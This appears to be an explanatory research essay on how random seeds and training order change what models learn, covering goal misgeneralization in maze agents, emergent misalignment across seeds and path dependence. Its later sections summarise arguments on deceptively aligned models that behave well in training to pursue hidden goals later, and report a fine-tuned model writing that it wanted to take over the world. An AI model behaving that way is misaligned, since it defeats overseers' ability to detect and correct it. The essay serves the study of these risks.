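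Tartaglini and colleagues state that the only randomness in these runs was how the training examples were divided into batches. They conclude that the order of the examples decided whether a network found the general solution. The gap was consistent across three different test sets, so it is unlikely to come from a few hard images. With only five seeds, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

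None of the other combinations of network and training objects had a gap on all three unfamiliar test sets. Many of them seem to have been unable to learn the general solution. The same vision transformer, fine-tuned on coloured shapes or photographs, had a median accuracy of 50% on squiggles, no better than guessing. The differences between seeds were therefore sharpest in the two setups that generalised best.

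### Rules of similar cost

Chance has little effect on which rule a network learns if one is much easier to learn than the others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or whether they were properly nested. The string ")(" passes the first test but fails the second. The training data contained no such strings, so both rules fitted it perfectly, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

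Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, and when training included weight decay, they all learned to count, regardless of the seed. Similarly, the networks in the earlier example of coloured shapes reportedly always sort by colour.

It is hard to tell from the data alone which rule is simpler for a network to implement. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two. Since weight decay favours small weights, one might have expected it to favour the same "simple" rule at every depth.

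On the unfamiliar strings, some one-layer networks without weight decay followed a third rule, which was to look only at the first symbol. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they trained on. So a network's behaviour on familiar inputs may not reveal the rule it will use on others.

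Pretraining can also change how runs divide. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, whereas BERT models had formed two. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, and its models did better on the misleading HANS pairs. The barriers between RoBERTa runs were about as high as those between BERT runs, so the RoBERTa runs had not all reached the same place. With BERT, training the final classifier by itself before fine-tuning the whole network also removed most of the clustering, probably because every run then began full fine-tuning from nearly the same point.

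### Learning near a threshold

Runs with different seeds are most likely to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs when a rule is just barely learnable. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on small black-and-white patterns. Each pattern consisted of groups of pixels, and every group had to contain an even number of black pixels. This rule is harder to learn when the groups are larger.

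The generators reliably learned the rule with groups of two, three or four pixels, after about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps respectively. Learning became unreliable with groups of six, and no generator learned the rule within a million steps with groups of nine or more.

Wang and colleagues explain this by whether a generator learns the rule before it memorises its training examples. In their experiments, the time at which a generator began to reproduce those examples depended on how many there were and hardly at all on the rule. With 4,096 examples, their fitted formula gives about 460,000 steps. If a rule takes about that long to learn, the generator may or may not learn it before memorisation begins. Generators failed to learn the rule for groups of six with 1,024 or 2,048 examples, where memorisation began sooner, but learned it with 4,096 or more.

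In the MMLU experiment, a moderate change in data or model size was similarly enough to make the split disappear. Once exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 seeds of the half-billion-weight model scored around or above the guessing level. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about three times as many weights, did so consistently with only 10%.

Larger models sometimes agree less, though. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on question formation, with 90% of the copied statements favouring the hierarchical rule. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on the conflicting questions, because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The extra capacity let each run follow a rule consistently, which made the runs differ more.

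### Weak evidence in the training data

Runs can agree more when the training data contains no evidence for a rule than when it contains a little. Without any centre-embedded statements in the data, none of the 50 runs in Qin and colleagues' experiment learned the hierarchical rule. Runs disagreed most when the data contained some support for each rule or an intermediate variety of sentence structures. Adding examples of the intended behaviour could therefore make the results of training less predictable until there are enough examples for runs to learn it consistently.

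Strong evidence in the training data can keep one behaviour stable across runs while others vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two of three fine-tuning runs scored about 76 on a benchmark and the third scored 68.7. Yet all three always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words, probably because the training examples demonstrated both the language and the length directly. Behaviour that seems like a matter of style or format is not always this stable, though. The share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the seeds.

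Weak evidence may also explain why Fehlauer and colleagues' language models agreed less about rare words than about common ones, since training data contains far fewer examples of each rare word.

### Tests outside the training distribution

Runs do not always differ much on inputs that training did not cover. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, altered brightness lowered average accuracy by 15 points, but the standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 points. McCoy and colleagues found that their 100 runs behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of HANS. One of the five includes sentences with "or", such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", which does not imply that the athletes saw the author. Every run scored between 0% and 3% on misleading sentences of this kind. These low scores look more like the result of a weakness in the training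 recipe than of unlucky seeds.

Runs that differ only in their random seed can also score very differently on ordinary test data. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes small models that learned to choose the right function name for a piece of text, partly by imitating a larger model. With one method, two of five seeds scored 31.5% and 48.7% on the ordinary test, while the best two scored above 80%. Delaying the imitation until later in training gave scores between 79% and 86% on all four seeds. Such differences are much less dangerous than those that appear only on unfamiliar inputs, because anyone who runs the standard test will notice them.

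Researchers can sometimes predict which runs will behave differently on unfamiliar inputs without testing them on any. The barriers that Juneja and colleagues measured on ordinary examples separated the models that handled HANS differently. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues identified attention heads in some of their parenthesis networks that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Networks with these heads usually followed the rule on unfamiliar strings.

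The heads were a sign of the rule but did not always cause it, since some worked against it. Li and colleagues also knew which two rules to look for because they had designed the task. For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers would first have to guess which rules might be competing.

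## Can chance differences between runs change the goals or values a model learns?

Chance differences between runs can change the goals that small simulated agents learn. When researchers retrained maze-solving agents and changed only the random seed, some agents sought a different object from the others but navigated just as well. The evidence from language models is more limited because most experiments compare only two or three runs. No one seems to have traced a difference in goals to a rounding error.

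### Why training can leave the goal open

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. The reward is meant to define the agent's goal, but it can do so only through the situations that occur in training.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with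 55.5% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right.

Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls *goal-environment ambiguity*. This is underspecification with goals instead of classification rules. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, what the system then learns depends on its built-in tendencies and on random effects such as the initial weights.

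A model can learn the wrong goal even if that goal sometimes earns less reward in training than the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose the reward for a level is at most 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training only brings the average reward to within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with a mouse that ignores the cheese. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.005 of the optimum might never correct the mistake.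 This proves that a run can learn the wrong goal, but it doesn't give the probability that it will.

### Maze agents that differ only in their seed

Langosco and colleagues reported that the unintended goals in their experiments were consistent across several random seeds. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

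In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this experiment with many more runs. They used smaller mazes and purer colours, which cut the time for one run from 40 hours on a GPU to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined both the initial weights and the training mazes. Then they tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

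The researchers measured skill and preference separately. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent needed to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Agents step on an object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching the same object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

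Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference, although they navigated well. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most were as skilful as before.

The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid, and the reward doesn't favour either. An agent that relies on the green grid will go to a green line, while one that relies on the red grid will go to the gem.

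This explanation accounts for much of the results, but not all. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choice between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected them all to behave alike. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents still split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

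Equally skilful agents from the same training recipe headed for different objects. They may have learned different goals, or they may all have learned the same goal and only recognised it differently. These two descriptions are hard to tell apart if a learned objective is whatever an agent's behaviour pursues.

Some differences were rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They searched many measurements for unusual agents, so they were likely to find something odd. One case in 512 is also compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

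### How much the training data decide

Changing the training data can strongly affect what agents pursue. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to seek it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of training history on 108 maze agents. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. Brown and Young tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even where training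 had given them no reason to prefer one object over another.

Brown and Young could also predict these preferences from the training history. In their model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training changes the values of the current target's features until their sum reaches a set level *V*. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a target changes the values by

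$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{V - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where *w* lists the values of the features and φ has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for the rest. Suppose that all values start at 0 and *V* is 4. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross".

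| Order of training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first agent would prefer a red ring to a black one, and the second would prefer the black ring. The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others. A version that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

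Each of these agents was trained with only one seed, so the experiment can't measure chance directly. But if seeds had largely decided the agents' preferences, training history would have predicted those preferences poorly. Chance probably mattered more in the green-line test because training had left two nearly equivalent ways to recognise the target.

Training can leave less to chance by seeking out situations in which the possible goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. For a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, those are the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In theory, an ideal version of these methods rules out a seriously wrong goal. Agents trained with current versions still sometimes misgeneralised, but less often than agents trained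 the ordinary way. The methods also need access to levels where the goals conflict, and a correct reward in those levels.

### A different goal or a less capable agent?

If an agent gets a low reward in a new environment, it may be pursuing something else, or it may just be bad at the task. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

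$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent were pursuing some goal *R*, averaged over possible goals. The second is the path's probability if the agent were following a fixed rule of behaviour *d* with no goal, averaged over possible rules. The two η terms measure how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the first probability is higher but the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

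In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The test is impractical in large environments because there are too many possible goals.

Even when an agent clearly has a goal, its behaviour may be consistent with several different goals. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

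Seeds can also have a large effect on competence alone. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) gave agents a target square on an 8×8 grid and rewarded them only for reaching it. Across 20 runs that differed only in their seed, the success rate ranged from 26% to 67% and averaged 44%.

Dash explained the failures by following each agent's moves from every starting square. Because a trained agent always makes the same move from a given square, every path ends at the goal, at another square where the agent stays put, or in a loop. If none of the squares next to the goal leads onto it, the agent can never arrive. Goals were usually hard to reach when half or fewer of the neighbouring squares led onto them. This rule flagged 93% of the low-success goals, and 92% of the goals it flagged had low success.

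The 41-point range is evidence of differences in skill, because these agents were given an explicit goal and often failed to reach it. It isn't evidence about whether seeds change what agents pursue, even though an agent that keeps ending up at the wrong square might seem to want to be there.

### Why reinforcement learning may amplify chance

In ordinary supervised training, two runs with the same data order train on the same examples, however far apart their weights are. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it learns from next. A small early difference between runs can therefore lead to different experiences, which change the weights and make later experiences differ even more. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this a "cascading effect" in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

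In one study, researchers trained agents to play the video game Breakout with software that produced identical weights every time. Then they let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs for each. In one set of runs, all the seeds were the same and only GPU rounding could differ. They found that a single source of randomness could substantially affect an agent's score, but they did not look for differences in goals.

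A well-known urn puzzle shows how chance can build up. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Suppose the colours stand for two goals that earn equal reward, and the share of red balls is the probability that an agent pursues the first goal. After one draw, this probability is either 2/3 or 1/3. Over many draws, it settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the new balls instead came from a fixed supply with equal numbers of each colour, the share of red balls would always end near one half.

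Real algorithms are more complicated than this. They average over many attempts, and some deliberately encourage exploration. But similar feedback could still occur whenever two kinds of behaviour get the same reward.

An agent's own behaviour can also correct a mistaken goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It first learned to chop too many, usually destroyed them all, and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough standing. Its behaviour had created situations in which chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible lead to different rewards. In another version, trees could not grow back once they were all gone, so the agent could never recover.

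Something similar may happen when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the answers are the same, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that by chance almost always gives one answer may therefore rarely try the alternative, so the chance difference could plausibly persist. I know of no experiment that isolates this effect.

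The evidence on how much these runs vary is mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports results from three seeds for each of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. With the accuracy reward, a measure of the model's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed. With the faithfulness reward, it ranged from +0.063 to +0.110. The spread among the accuracy-reward runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards' averages.

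*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes much steadier results from training language models to write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 percentage points with 32 billion weights and between 0.7 and 1.0 with 7 billion. When the researchers changed the tests used for the reward, the balance between kinds of failure also changed in the same way in every seed. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always turn small differences into large ones.

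### Emergent misalignment with different seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that it wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, nearly all with two seeds. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in average score between the secure and insecure versions for the five models with an effect. Asterisks mark statistically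 significant differences.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models had a significant effect with both seeds. Three had a significant effect with one seed but not the other, six had none with either, and one had results for only one seed.

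All three inconsistent models became more misaligned with both seeds, and the effect just missed significance in one case (p = 0.051), so the results don't show that chance decided whether these models became misaligned. The p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply enough uncertainty that the 0.95 gap between its two seeds could easily be noise in the test. The seed may well have affected how misaligned some models became, but two runs per model are too few to measure this.

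The misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had largely learned to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the seven runs that ended misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant effect. In five of those runs, they had learned at least 90%. The timing sometimes depended on the seed. Qwen3-235B trained for 24 of 40 steps without a significant effect with one seed, but only 12 with the other.

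A model whose training is stopped early may still be unsafe, because a test that finds no significant effect may have been too weak to detect one. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

Training data had a larger effect than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, and stopping early could not prevent this while preserving at least 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. Repeated runs on the same data would not reveal this sensitivity.

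*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach a better-aligned solution in one fine-tuning by varying the learning schedule. The researchers found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence that the course of training has limited influence once the data are fixed, though they may have missed a better solution.

Two runs could also have the same overall rate of misalignment but show different types of harmful behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight types separately, because models fine-tuned on different data can have equal overall rates but very different mixes of these behaviours. Whether different seeds can have this effect is a separate question, which a single average score could not answer. It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment amounts to a goal. A model may tend to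 complete sentences with threats without pursuing any aim consistently across tasks.

### Political values and the order of training

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models acquire opinions from unbalanced data. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Then they trained three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

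When most of the training answers matched one group, an even larger share of the models' answers to those questions matched it too. This main pattern held across three seeds. The mix of training answers also affected the models' answers to questions outside the training data, though less strongly.

Models trained on balanced data usually agreed about equally with each group, but this measure is an average over many questions, so it could hide chance differences in individual answers. If chance decided each of 100 answers separately, a model would still agree with each group between 40% and 60% of the time in about 95% of runs. Two such models could have similar scores but different opinions on half of the questions. Comparing runs question by question would show whether this happens.

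Earlier preferences were hard to remove with some methods. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers returned every model tested to equal agreement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong preference. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored the balance.

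Models with similar current opinions could still differ in how easily their answers changed, depending on their history. Liu and colleagues compared models that had favoured the Republican answers throughout with models that had started out neutral and come to favour them later. They tried five ways of changing the models' answers, using prompts or direct changes to the weights and activations. Among models trained in two stages, all five methods changed more answers in those that had started out neutral.

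### Equal behaviour, different response to training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether models that behave alike also respond alike to further training. They made six copies of a partly trained language model, which had about a billion weights and had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or text about safety. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way to refuse harmful requests.

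At this point, the web-text and safety-text models were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then gave both models the same further training and measured how much less often each one refused harmful requests.

| Further training | Drop in refusals, web text (points) | Drop in refusals, safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
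| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO on an arithmetic task | 16.9 | 6.1 |

Both models learned the arithmetic task equally well, so a difference in learning doesn't explain why the web-text model lost more refusals. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, so the extra training on safety text had preserved a general habit of refusing. With DPO, safety text gave much more protection when it came last than when 500 million tokens of web text followed it.

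The models in this experiment differed by 500 million tokens of deliberately chosen text, about 1% of what they had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show that a tiny disturbance can have such an effect. When that text was only about 0.01% of earlier training, the difference in refusals almost disappeared.

The results also varied little between the three seeds Lu and colleagues used for the later stages. After DPO, the overall drop in refusals had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the web-text model and 0.1 for the safety-text model. At least in these stages, the content of the earlier data mattered much more than chance.

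*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a related experiment on two checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model, taken 5 billion training tokens apart. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, yet their results differed across sets of 16 runs. Neither checkpoint was learning from its own answers, so the difference must have come from the starting weights. Here too, the starting weights differed by far more than a rounding error.

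### From a rounding error to a different goal

Experiments support several of the steps by which a rounding error might change a goal, but not the whole sequence.

| Cause and effect | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding changes the final weights | Language models with about a billion weights | Observed |
| Rounding changes individual answers | Image classifiers, and refusals in same-seed language models | Observed |
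| Rounding changes an agent's skill | Breakout agents of Nagarajan and colleagues | Observed in five runs |
| A new seed changes what an agent seeks but not its skill | Maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Observed |
| A new seed changes a language model's values | Misalignment scores of Schreiber and Goldstein | Suggested by two runs per model |
| Rounding changes what an agent seeks | None | Inferred |

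In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a one-bit change made image classifiers differ nearly as much as a new seed did. So if a new seed can change which object an agent seeks, a rounding error probably can too.

There are two reasons for doubt. The seeds in the maze experiment also changed the training mazes, a much larger difference than a rounding error and one that continues throughout training. In Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, rounding had much less effect than a new seed.

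Researchers could test this inference by training 100 maze agents with the same initial weights and seed, letting only GPU rounding vary, and checking whether the agents still divide between the red and green lines. At 40 minutes per run, this would take only about 67 hours on one GPU.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that a share *p* of all runs of a recipe would have some trait, such as pursuing the wrong goal. The probability that none of *n* independent runs has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

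$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without the trait | Upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If three runs of a training recipe are all harmless, more than half of the runs from that recipe could still be harmful. Three is a common number of runs, and OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The same reasoning applies when every run has the trait. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the two models that became misaligned with both seeds could become misaligned in as few as 22% of runs.

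Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in one run out of 500, researchers would need about 1,500 runs. That would have been hard even in the original maze environment, where each run took 40 hours, and repeating the full training of a large language model that many times is not feasible.

These bounds also assume that the test always detects the trait. If it detects the trait in only half of the runs that have it, 59 clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to 10%. Repeating only the fine-tuning makes more runs practical, but they all start from the same pretrained weights, so they can't reveal differences that arose by chance during pretraining.

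## Does sensitivity to tiny changes mean that training is path-dependent?

Sensitivity to tiny changes does not by itself make training path-dependent in the sense that matters for safety. A rounding error can change almost every weight in a network without changing the objective the network learns, or at least without changing the odds of each possible objective. Researchers disagree partly because they use "path dependence" for several properties that don't always occur together.

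### From chaos to objectives

The argument from chaos to path dependence has four steps:

1. A tiny change early in training alters nearly all the final weights.
2. Networks with different weights can compute different functions.
3. Networks that compute different functions may pursue different objectives.
4. The objective therefore depends on accidents during training.

Good evidence supports step 1. The same-seed reruns of Chang and colleagues' billion-weight language model ended almost as far apart as runs with different seeds. Step 2 is also true, but the functions may differ only a little. In the two-weight network that learns to output its input, they don't differ at all.

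Step 3 is the weakest because an objective is a pattern across many decisions, and a network can change many of those decisions without changing the pattern. An agent that passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right is still heading for the same coin. Step 4 follows only if training could produce more than one objective and chance affects which one the network learns. Chaos makes it easy for chance to have an effect, but it doesn't make more than one objective possible.

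Chaos can be evidence against one kind of path dependence, in which a model's important properties persist once it has acquired them. A check halfway through training is a good guide to the final model if those properties persist, but it would predict very little if training kept amplifying tiny differences in them until the end. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers are very sensitive to tiny changes at first and soon become much more stable, at least as measured by loss barriers. Chance events early in training could therefore still have lasting effects.

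### Two views of how training finds a solution

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) uses path dependence to analyse the danger of deceptively aligned models. Such a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. During training it acts just like a model with the intended goal, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others.

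If path dependence is high, researchers who want to predict the result of training have to study how many changes a model needs to reach a solution and how much each change improves its performance. If path dependence is low, they can mostly ignore these steps and compare the possible solutions directly, for example by how simple they are.

Evhub expects deception to be the default whether path dependence is high or low, assuming that the model must fully understand what its developers want. With high path dependence, the model starts with rough goals, such as moving to the right of the screen. Correcting these goals takes many steps with diminishing returns, while turning one into a long-term goal takes a single short change. That change immediately improves performance, because the model now has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

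If path dependence is low, the argument is about simplicity. A model with the intended goal has to represent that goal exactly, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to pretend to have it, so a deceptive model can have a simpler goal. A deceptive model also has to do some extra reasoning before it acts. That would count against it if training favoured fast computation, but evhub doubts that this is enough to prevent deception.

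Path dependence still affects what developers should do. If it is high, they can inspect and correct a model early, before it has any reason to hide its goals. If it is low, they have to change which solutions training favours. Evhub measures the size of the required change in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. A change of 10 bits corresponds to odds of about 1 in 1,000, and fairly simple methods might achieve it. A change of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training.

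One piece of evidence for high path dependence is that when McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, the resulting models handled some kinds of misleading examples very differently. However, the models were fairly consistent on most other kinds, so chance affected some kinds of generalisation much more than others.

evhub cites *grokking* as evidence of low path dependence. In grokking, a small network trains on an arithmetic task for a long time without learning a general rule, then suddenly finds an exact solution. What it learned earlier doesn't seem to matter. But Zhong and colleagues' networks used different algorithms for modular addition, so training may determine which answers a network gives but not how it computes them.

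Evhub also cites work by Mingard and colleagues that compared gradient descent with drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only those that fitted the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. This suggests that the details of the path training takes don't matter much, but different runs could still reach different solutions. If random drawing produced one solution 70% of the time and another 30%, gradient descent could do the same.

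Evhub leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both views plausible and expected many cases to fall in between.

### What each view predicts about different developers

A related post on the forum LessWrong, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, sets out what to expect at each extreme.

| Prediction | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Check halfway through training | Usually still valid at the end | Later changes may make it invalid |
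| Another run of the same recipe | May turn out differently | Turns out much the same |
| Similar training by another developer | May turn out differently | Turns out much the same |
| Early intervention | Can have a lasting effect | Later training mostly erases it |

Suppose one developer finds a training method that produces a safe model, and another copies it with slightly different software, data and settings. If path dependence is high, these small differences could make the second model unsafe. They might also make it less capable, which would alert the second developer that something was wrong, but according to the post, alignment is probably more sensitive to such changes than capability is. If path dependence is low, small differences matter much less.

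Comparing random seeds can't settle whether training is path-dependent, because two developers' recipes differ in more than chance. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), a position paper, argues that the choice of optimiser influences which region of weight space a network reaches and the final model's properties. A hundred runs with one optimiser might all produce similar models, and so might a hundred with another, while the two groups differ.

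The table also assumes that if early training predicts the final model, then other runs don't, and vice versa. The post leaves open whether this is true. Evhub describes an intermediate case in which early training and other runs are both good predictors, because similar runs develop in the same way from early on.

### Three properties with one name

We can distinguish three properties. *Noise sensitivity* is how much tiny disturbances change the final weights. *Outcome spread* is how much the finished models differ in an important property, such as their objective. *Steerability* is how easily a deliberate early intervention changes that property.

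Suppose that every run of a recipe ends with either objective A or objective B. Early in training, the weights pass close to a dividing line, and the side they pass on decides the objective. Chance pushes each run by a random amount *z*, which follows a normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations. The recipe adds a constant push of 0.52 towards A. A run ends with A if z + 0.52 is above zero, which has the probability

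$$P(A)=\Phi(0.52)\approx 0.70$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Nobody can predict a single run without knowing all the noise, and a rounding error can change the outcome of a run that passes very close to the line. But the share of runs that end with A is stable. In about 95% of experiments with 1,000 runs each, it will be between 67% and 73%.

Now suppose that a developer adds a deliberate push of 1.8 towards A. The probability becomes

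$$P(A)=\Phi(0.52+1.8)\approx 0.99$$

In a network with a million weights, random noise is spread over a million directions, and typically only about a thousandth of its length lies along any one of them. A push in exactly the right direction could therefore be over 500 times smaller than the total noise and still raise the share of A from 70% to 99%, but that direction is hard to find.

Some systems with two outcomes are harder to steer. The starting points that lead to A and B might be as finely mixed as the successful and failed settings in Sohl-Dickstein's map of trainability. A tiny change to the starting weights would then draw the outcome again with the same odds. To improve the odds, the developer would have to change something more general, such as the data or the learning rate.

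| Case | Does noise change the weights? | Do outcomes differ between runs? | Can a small early push choose the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with one best solution | Only briefly | No | No |
| Two-weight network that outputs its input | Yes | No, the function is the same | No |
| A and B with a clear dividing line | Yes | Yes, 70% to 30% | Yes |
| A and B finely mixed | Yes | Yes, 70% to 30% | Only by repeated attempts |

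In one real case, the half-billion-weight models of Zhao and colleagues fell into two groups, and the odds of landing in each changed with the share of exam questions in the training data. The researchers suggest that a small model doesn't have room for every skill, so the initial weights and the data order influence which ones it learns.

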